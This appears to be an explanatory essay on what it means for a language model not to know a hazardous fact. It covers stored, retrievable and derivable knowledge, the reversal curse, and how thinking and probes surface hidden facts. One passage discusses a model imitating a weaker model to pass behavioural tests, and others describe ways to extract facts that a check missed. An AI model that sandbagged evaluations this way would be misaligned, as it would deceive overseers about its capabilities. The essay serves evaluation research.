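# Stored, retrievable and derivable knowledge in language models, and which of them a hazard check must rule out

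## What could it mean to say that a model is unaware of a hazard?

A claim of unawareness is a statement by a developer or outside evaluator that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not know some hazardous fact. A hazardous fact is one that would help someone cause serious harm and that the developer wants the model neither to know nor to supply. A hazard check is the set of tests used to support the claim.

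Saying that a model "does not know" a hazardous fact can mean that it did not learn the fact in training, that it learned the fact but no question brings it out, or that it could not work the fact out even with time to reason, a search engine and a large set of documents. A model can lack knowledge in only one of these senses, so a test has to match the sense that the claim relies on.

### Weights, context and tools

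A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. This long first stage is called pre-training. It is followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing weights to the public, defines weights as the numbers that capture what a model has learned. The file of weights has no separate entries for what the model has learned, so nobody can open it and delete an entry for bleach.

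A finished model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text the model receives when it runs, including the question, any documents the user supplies and the results of any tools. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that breaks a problem into steps before the answer. Tools such as web search bring in material that training never put into the weights.

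It therefore matters whether a claim of unawareness is about the model or the product built around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, found no consistent boundary between the two, and proposed one. They define the model as the trained weights and the network's architecture, and assign everything else, including prompts and retrieved documents, to the surrounding system. One of their cases is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may have remained in the model. Conversely, a developer might keep a fact out of the weights entirely but ship the model with a web search that finds it in seconds.

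### Why developers make the claim

Some claims that a model is unaware of a hazard are based on data filtering, which removes documents on a topic before training so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering for biological hazards produces a model that "durably lacks such knowledge". Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but what they filter for varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to the future. A developer who reports filtering its data for safety may therefore never have looked for the hazardous fact.

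Other claims of unawareness follow unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Unlearning is attractive because nobody can misuse a dangerous ability that the model lacks. But *Shaping capabilities*, the paper on filtering, describes capabilities as extremely hard to remove once a pre-trained model has them.

The claim that a model is unaware of a hazard matters most when a developer is deciding whether to release the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one kind, the inability argument. Testers list the ways someone could use the system to cause unacceptable harm, then design harmless stand-in tasks that anyone causing harm in those ways would have to master. They then show that the model fails these tasks even after being fine-tuned to pass them. The conclusion covers "any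 realistic deployment setting", and the argument is supposed to hold even if the developer published the weights and lifted every restriction.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on a model's inability to cause harm, and that later ones would abandon this argument as models improved. Some developers have already had to abandon it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

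### Stored, retrievable, derivable

Researchers use the word "know" loosely, often counting a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model that answers Berlin may answer Hamburg when the sentence is reworded, as *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper applies five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. Under the strictest, a model knows a fact only if it also believes everything that follows logically from that fact. In the paper's survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

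A hazard check can leave that dispute alone and ask about more specific properties:

- A fact is **stored** if the weights carry it, whether or not the model can state it when asked. Some papers say "encoded".
- A stored fact is **retrievable** if the model states it under some stated set of prompts.
- A fact is **derivable** if the model can reach it from other facts by reasoning, tools or supplied documents, within stated resources.

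Household cleaning products carry a warning never to mix bleach with ammonia, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. If this warning appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, and the model answers "no" when asked whether the two are safe to mix, the warning is stored and retrievable.

A second model completes the warning if the prompt contains the opening words of the label. Ask it which products to keep apart under the sink, and the pair never comes up. The warning is just as much in the weights, and it is retrievable under one set of prompts and not under the other. (A well-documented relative of this is the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer with A when asked about B.)

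For a third model, the developer removed every label, safety leaflet and news story about the mixture from the training data but left in the school chemistry. The warning was never stored in this model, but it is derivable. When the model uses a chain of thought, it combines the facts that bleach is a reactive chlorine compound, that ammonia reacts with such compounds, and that the products include harmful gases, and it advises against mixing bleach and ammonia.

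*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses animals to illustrate how a prompt can reintroduce a concept that was removed from a model. Suppose a model knows what ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and galloping mean, and these define a cat (ears, eyes and a tail), a tiger (a big striped cat) and a zebra (big, striped and galloping). Even if the tiger is removed perfectly, every part of its definition remains, because the same parts define the cat and the zebra. A user can then reintroduce the tiger by describing a big striped cat in the prompt. Removing stripes as well would damage the model's concept of a zebra. The paper argues that such a reconstruction is possible but does not measure how often real models manage it. The argument applies even to the best removal imaginable, a model that never saw the concept.

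An evaluator who sees only the final answer cannot tell the first model from the third. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* when measuring which facts models store. They switched thinking off for the storage tests because a model might otherwise reach the right answer by inference or an educated guess. They classify a fact as "inference without encoding" if the model fails to reproduce it in those tests but gets it right with thinking on. They caution that the model may still have stored such a fact without the tests detecting it.

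The logical relations are these:

| If this holds | does this follow? | Why, in the bleach example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrievable | Stored: yes | By definition, only a stored warning can be retrieved |
| Stored | Retrievable: no | The warning may come out only after the label's opening words, or never |
| Derivable | Stored: no | The third model never read the warning |
| Stored | Derivable: no | A model may recite the label and have no chemistry to infer it from |
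| Neither retrievable nor derivable | Not stored: no | The warning may sit in the weights where no prompt or tool reaches it |

People tend to get the last row wrong by treating derivation as the strongest test. A model may still contain a fact that it fails to produce when given every tool and plenty of time.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, came close to finding facts that a model stores but no prompt can retrieve. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to score candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts. They used only one phrasing per question, so another prompt might have worked. Even so, the result shows that a model can fail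 to produce a fact in many attempts and still store it. This matters most when outsiders have the weights, because they can fine-tune the model instead of relying on prompts.

Proof that a model's weights lack a fact would rule out retrieval, but it would not show whether the model could derive the fact.

### What the words leave open

A claim that knowledge is retrievable is incomplete without the prompts and the number of attempts. A claim that it is derivable also needs the tools, documents and time available to the model. Without these details, two evaluators can report opposite results for the same weights and both be right.

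How capable a model appears can depend heavily on its scaffolding, the software that connects it to its tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. After a different team built better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An evaluator who wrote "cannot do this" after the first result would have mistaken a limit of the scaffolding for a limit of the model. The benchmark measured a skill, while a hazard check may concern a fact, but an evaluator can make the same mistake in either case.

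A rare behaviour is more likely to appear the more queries a model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. If that chance is p for every query, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, but over 100,000 queries it is almost certain to appear. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

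Whether a model counts as unaware also depends on how often it must succeed before it is said to have a capability or know a fact. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Calderon and colleagues also require reliable success before they say a model "knows" a fact. They ask four questions about each fact, sample eight replies to each question, and say the model knows the fact only if more than half of the gradable replies to every question are right. To count a fact as stored, they require the same majority on at least one of two tasks that imitate the original text.

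Those standards are sensible for an assistant that people want to rely on, but they are far too lenient for a hazard check that uses them to show a model lacks a fact, because someone looking for the fact needs only one phrasing to work once. Under these standards, a model "does not know" the fact if it states it every time on three questions but stumbles on the fourth, or if it gets each question right in four replies out of eight.

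### One success against any number of failures

Without those limits, a claim of unawareness is a universal negative, meaning that the model never produces the fact, whatever the prompt, tools, supplied documents or number of attempts. A single correct reply refutes the claim, but no finite run of failures proves it, because the next prompt might work. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point, that a success establishes a lower bound on what the model can do, while a failure doesn't establish an upper bound.

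Failed attempts to elicit a fact are still evidence, and sometimes we can quantify how strong it is. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, we can rule out a success rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 successes in a million requests. The bound also holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones users will write, and someone trying hard to extract the fact is unlikely to write similar prompts.

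The calculation also assumes that the model is not hiding anything. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. The proof covers only perfect imitation, in a simplified setting where the same input always gets the same reply and nothing carries over between tests. A skilled enough evaluator might catch a model that imitates less well. Still, Mahran's conclusion seems a sound standard for judging safety cases: anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

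Tests can settle a narrower claim, such as "In 1,000 replies to each of these 200 phrasings, with thinking on and no web search, the model never stated the warning about bleach." Whether that is enough depends on who will be asking. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need only cover what people could get out of the model, provided that the evaluators search better than attackers do. They doubt that current evaluations meet that condition, and if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers are in essentially the same position as the evaluators.

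## Why can a model state a fact when asked one way and miss it when asked another?

A model might complete the warning on a bleach label but never mention it when someone asks about the products under the sink. It is hard to prove that a real model does this, because outsiders rarely know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on. Researchers get around this by training models on invented facts. For example, they invented Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, so a model that can identify her must have learned about her from their training data, in wording they chose.

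### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random, and fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on short sentences linking each name to its description. For 30 celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third group appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then tested the model on the first two groups with prompts it had not seen.

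| Order in the training sentences | Correct when given the name | Correct when given the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

These scores are for the largest GPT-3 model. The 50% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder to produce for a long description than for a name.

A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the reverse, so Berglund and colleagues also checked whether it gave the right name even a slightly higher probability than a wrong one. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. Sampling more replies would therefore be no better than picking names at random, which makes this failure worse than the rare successes in the last section, where an evaluator could hope to see the answer that way.

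The team also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the parent's child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. The paper's abstract compares 79% with 33%, which understates the gap because the second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, the comparison is 100% against 33%.

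Berglund and colleagues call this second result tentative, since they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI might also have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But they saw the same gap in Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These models and their percentages are now long out of date, but training a model to predict the next word, as these were, is still the standard method.

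### Why only one direction improves

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training on a sentence adjusts the weights so that each of its tokens becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Write A for the name and B for the description. The probability of the whole sentence is then a product:

P("A is B") = P(A) × P(is | A) × P(B | A is)

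The last factor is what the model needs to answer "Who is Daphne Barrington?", and training pushes it up. To answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", the model needs a high P(A | B is), which belongs to a different sentence:

P("B is A") = P(B) × P(is | B) × P(A | B is)

Training on the first sentence never calculates that factor, so it puts no direct pressure on it.

Bayes' rule doesn't imply that a model that learns to follow A with B will also learn to follow B with A. By the rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B), so making B likelier after A should raise the probability that a sentence ending in B began with A. The probability that a sentence beginning with B will end with A is a different quantity. For example, "Merry Christmas" is a very common phrase, but that doesn't make "merry" likely to follow "Christmas".

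A patient user may be able to get around this rule by listing every name that might be the answer, asking the model about each one, and keeping the name that elicits the right description. Each question then goes from name to description, as the training sentences do.

A model could still, in principle, learn to answer the reverse question. People often write the same fact both ways round, so the model could learn that "B is A" becomes likelier once "A is B" has appeared. Berglund and colleagues included the third group of celebrities to encourage this, but it didn't work. In a brief sketch of an explanation, they suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's internal representation of A to include information about B. The update depends only on how well the model just predicted B, not on whether it will later need to predict A, so it need not add information about A to the representation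 of B, even though that would make sense.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes models' failure to state a known fact in reverse to the left-to-right order of training. It used controlled data to test whether the models instead didn't understand how to invert a relation, for instance that the inverse of "parent of" is "child of", and rejected that explanation. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

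The fact must also answer the reverse question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, Daphne may be a director, but she isn't the only one, so a model asked to name any director makes no mistake if it doesn't name her.

### One wording or several

A model can miss a fact even when the question runs in the same direction as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch only on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, which always gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the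 other half. The training data included biographies of this second half, but no questions about them.

When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the preceding text, they predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name.

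Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies that stated the same facts in different wording, with the sentences shuffled, and the score rose to 96.6%. Rewording alone raised it to 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five times raised it to 70%.

To explain the difference, the researchers used probes to find where in a biography the model's internal activity first revealed each fact. In models trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe identified all six facts almost every time before the text had stated any of them.

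The first kind of model had tied the employer to everything that came before it in the biography. It had learned roughly that "the person born on October 2, 1996, who went to MIT, works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply enough of those details. The fact is stored, and it is retrievable if the prompt is the biography itself.

A model may be able to retrieve a hazardous fact that appears in only one obscure document, as another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggests. They added 100,000 more people with five varied biographies each to the training data, and left the original group with one each. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed and the fine-tuning included no questions about them. The varied biographies seem to have taught the model to attach facts to names in general. Adding a large body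 of ordinary text didn't have this effect, so the documents about well-covered subjects probably have to resemble the obscure one. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet will include many kinds of documents about well-covered subjects.

Varied wording does not fix the reversal curse, however. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models facts about a person and asked for the person's name. The models scored close to zero even when the question included all six facts and asked only for a first name. They did no better after training on five reworded and shuffled biographies with the full name at the start of every sentence. Scores improved only when the biographies put some facts before the name.

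Smaller changes to a question also mattered. A model could give a person's full birth date but struggle to give the year alone. It could name a person's employer and then the city where they worked, but fail when asked for the city first. In both cases the model had to write one piece of information before it could give the next.

Writing things down can also help a model answer a reverse question. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the 2023 version of GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could supply the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time. It could find the previous verse in the Bible, though, by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. A chain of thought can turn a backward question into a series of forward ones if the training text includes something to count by, such as verse numbers.

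### What weakens the effect

The reversal curse applies to facts that a model has to recall from its weights. If "A is B" is in the context, models can reverse it easily, and nearly every size of GPT-3 did so 100% of the time when Berglund and colleagues checked. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on the sentences about invented celebrities or put all the sentences in its context. The model reversed them almost perfectly when they were in context, but its accuracy was near zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

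In this test, near zero is worse than guessing. The researchers scored four candidate names and checked which one the model rated most probable, so a random choice would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always favoured names that it had seen at the end of training sentences, whatever the question was. A model can therefore miss an answer because training has made other answers too probable. (The test didn't show the model the four names. When the question does list the options, models can often pick out a name that they couldn't produce unaided, as Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*.)

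Fine-tuning doesn't always fail so completely. Lampinen and colleagues built another dataset around 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The facts in this dataset supported one another, and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts can help a model infer the reversal. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have seen that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" easier to infer. Knowledge about a real hazard is probably closer to this than to a list of facts about unrelated celebrities, because chemistry textbooks contain many related facts. If so, the zero scores in the celebrity experiments exaggerate how one-sided a model's knowledge of a real subject would be.

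Developers can also reduce the effect through training. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences and added them to the fine-tuning data. Gemini then answered reversed questions about the invented celebrities roughly as well as it did with the sentences in context.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used each training text twice, once as written and once cut into chunks placed in reverse order. The words within each chunk keep their order so that the model doesn't learn to write "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". The reversed copy trains the model to predict what came earlier in a sentence from what came later, which the original copy does not. In a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy at naming invented celebrities from their descriptions rose from 0% to 99%. For celebrities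 whose descriptions had come first in training, accuracy at giving the description from the name rose from 4% to 70%.

The gains on real people were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained models of 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity from a parent, allowing ten tries. The best version of reverse training succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. When they repeated the biography test, the reverse-trained models could usually name a person from all six facts, but still scored close to zero when given only the birth date, which was too weak a cue on its own.

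### One two-way fact or two one-way facts?

A model that answers in both directions might have learned a single fact that works both ways, or it might have learned each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models trained with two methods that weaken the reversal curse to see which had happened.

One method, masked language modelling, hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. The other trains an ordinary left-to-right model on a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. Most facts appeared in both orders in the training data, but the tested facts appeared in only one. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, masked language modelling scored 86.4%, the second method 45.0%, and ordinary training near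 zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the name, so the model still had to fill in other words but never had to work out A from B. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. Filling in a hidden name is essentially the same task as answering a reversed question, so the two methods had been training the model in the reverse direction.

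Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity when recalling a fact and when recalling its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, though they ought to be close together, or at least consistently linked, if the model held one two-way fact. In models trained with the second method, a probe couldn't tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to an unrelated fact. In those trained with masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models behave as if they store two separate entries.

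This is decent evidence that models store two one-way facts, at least in small models. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, the comparison of distances used 20 facts, and the probes could detect only simple linear links, so they might have missed a more complicated one. The results also overturn the 2023 conclusion of Allen-Zhu and Li, who ruled out models that read in both directions as a remedy because such models struggled in their experiments even with forward questions.

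Diffusion language models, a newer design, also fill in blanks anywhere in a text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reading in both directions has not eliminated reversal failures in these models either. The paper also notes that editing a model can change a fact in one direction and leave the reverse unchanged. A developer who removes a hazardous fact and then tests only the edited direction could easily miss that the reverse remains.

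### What a failed question shows

When a model misses a fact, this shows only that it failed to state the fact when asked that way. The question may have reversed the order in which the model learned the fact, or left out a detail that the model had tied to the fact in training. The model may also have needed to write something else before it could state the fact.

This matters for a hazard check because training texts and testers' questions tend to present a hazard in opposite orders. An encyclopedia article or a safety leaflet usually names a product and then describes what it does. A tester checking a model for dangerous knowledge will naturally start with the danger and ask, "Which two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed?" A model might fail that question and still answer correctly when asked, "What happens if I mix bleach with ammonia?"

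The model's failure to answer the question would then give little reassurance. Someone who already suspects those two products can ask about them directly, and someone who doesn't can ask about every pair of products in the cupboard, which is only 45 pairs for ten products.

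## How much does a model store that it does not say when asked?

Experiments with invented people prove that a model can store a fact and fail to state it. They can't show how often this happens in a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know what its developer trained it on. Calderon and colleagues therefore assumed that every such model was trained on Wikipedia. For their benchmark, WikiProfile, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each. They put the questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with thinking on and off. Gemini also graded the replies, about 4.5 million of them. On a sample of 4,160 replies, GPT-5 agreed with 98.2% of Gemini's grades.

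### Ten questions about a bassist

One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test whether a model stores this fact. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to the word before Paterson's name, for the model to continue. The other adds a direct question about the bassist's name after the same passage, because a model trained to chat might continue the passage in some other sensible way.

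Another four questions test the model's knowledge of the fact without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds like something a person would type. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

A fact counts as stored if the model, over eight attempts, usually gets at least one of the two storage questions right, and as known only if it usually gets all four knowledge questions right. One storage question is enough because the passage doesn't contain Paterson's name, so a model that supplies it has probably taken it from its weights, even if it fails the other question. Knowledge has a stricter standard because we expect someone who knows a fact to answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed.

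In the first section's terms, this storage test is a retrieval test with an unusually helpful prompt, because anyone who pastes in the start of the Wikipedia article can retrieve every fact that passes. The test misses some stored facts and could also count a lucky guess as storage, though Calderon and colleagues tried to discard answers that a reader could guess from the passage.

Together, the storage and knowledge tests sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in three of the models. The researchers call storage "encoding".

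| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

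### Most missed facts are stored

Gemini 3 Pro stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 stored 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite storing them. With thinking, those figures fell to 11% and 12%. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33% for the first pair, but its detailed results support 26–34%.)

These models therefore stored most of the facts they failed to recall. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall even with thinking, 87% were stored. For GPT-5.2, the share was 72%. If a strong model fails a question about something on Wikipedia, it has probably stored the answer.

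When a very small model misses a question, that is decent evidence that it hasn't stored the fact, but the evidence gets weaker as models grow. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to store 85% of the facts tested, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. Over the same range, the share of facts that the model stored but couldn't recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

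"Not recalled" is a broad category, though, because a fact falls into it if the model fails any of the four questions. Of the facts that the larger models missed without thinking, they missed 40–50% only in reverse and another 15–30% in both directions. So in most cases the model could still answer reliably in one direction. For the strongest models, very roughly, only 4–10% of all the facts were stored but missed in both directions. The headline figure of 26–34% fairly measures how unreliable these models are as reference works, but it overstates how much someone willing to ask twice would be unable to retrieve.

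Rare facts were harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without thinking it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it stored, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed models' trouble with obscure subjects to limited storage capacity. That explanation no longer fits the strongest models well, at least on Wikipedia.

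None of 104 comparisons between Wikipedia-like and natural phrasings of a question found a statistically significant difference in overall success rate. This probably doesn't conflict with the experiments on invented biographies, where varied wording in training decided whether a model could answer at all. The web repeats many Wikipedia facts in different words, so these models were probably in the same position as those that had read five varied biographies. Overall success rates could also stay the same even if the two phrasings brought out different facts.

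### Recognising an answer

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. When the models only had to pick the answer from four options, nine did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the fact in both directions, and that the reversal curse is therefore a failure of recall and not of learning. They reason that a model that had learned only one direction should also struggle to recognise the reverse answer. This inference seems too quick. The options for the reversed question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can get from "Love and Money" to "Paterson", but not back, could still answer by checking which of the four bands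 leads to Paterson. Thinking was off, so it would have to do this without writing anything down, but reading a band's name may be enough to bring up its members. The result is therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models keep separate entries for the two directions.

Whichever explanation is right, a multiple-choice question can reveal a stored fact that an open question does not. An evaluator who uses only open questions will underestimate what a model stores. Multiple-choice questions can lead to the opposite mistake, because a model can reach the right answer by eliminating three silly options without storing anything about the fourth.

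### Why thinking helps with facts that need no reasoning

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they stored but couldn't recall directly, and 5–20% of the facts that they hadn't stored. The paper also gives the second range as 5–15% in one place, but its detailed results fit the wider range better, with GPT-5-mini at about 19%. For the strongest models, this second figure is based on very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to store only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered around six of them.

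It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model remember who played bass, since there are no steps to work through. The models trained to think became right more consistently when they did so, which can't be explained by thinking making replies more varied and one of the eight more likely to be right by luck. That may explain the results for the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step. Most of them became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right nearly every time.

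Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They took three models whose thinking can be turned on or off and asked each one 2,000 mostly simple questions from two sets, 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. On one set, it nearly doubled the open model Qwen3-32B's score at high k. So thinking brought out answers that the models would otherwise hardly ever have given. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than the simple ones.

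Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. The researchers deleted what Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking and replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less. For example, with thinking off, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking on, it correctly gave 2018, although its thoughts contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search for the answer. The repeated phrase also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

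Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers, and the model can apparently use those passes even when the tokens are meaningless filler. On one set of questions, though, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

The rest of the benefit came from what the model wrote. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from its thoughts, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly. Given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

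They call this factual priming and found it in both sets of questions. The related facts helped much more than filler and recovered most of the benefit of thinking. The lists might still have named the answer in some other connection. When they removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still clearly helped more than filler.

Priming can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When every fact that the model recalled while thinking was true, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, the figures were 26.4% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, which would explain some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question.

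This doesn't prove that a model which answers after thinking had stored the answer, because it may have inferred it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of Oasis playing their first show at the Boardwalk. A model might infer this from knowing that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for early gigs. They think recall more likely explains most of the gains, because thinking helps so much more with stored facts. But they concede that a model which doesn't store a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The distinction matters for a hazard check if the developer claims that the weights lack the fact, but hardly matters if the developer claims only that users can't get it.

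A check that runs with thinking on may still miss some of what the model can recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, which such models don't need for mathematics. They conclude that the models don't do their best reasoning about recall by default, and that rewarding right answers in further training can improve it. The priming results also suggest that a specialist who fills the prompt with true facts about the surrounding subject may get an answer that a novice who asks only the question would not.

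### Ranking answers without asking for one

All these tests depend on what the model writes. *Inside-Out*, the study in which Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a model never gave in 1,000 attempts, instead defines a model's knowledge of the answer to a question as the extent to which it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Take a question q, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and form every pair of a right answer a and a wrong answer b. Let S(q, a) be a score for how good the answer a looks, using only information from the model. Then

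K = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

If K is 1, every right answer beats every wrong one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge. (The full definition also averages over all the ways of phrasing the question.)

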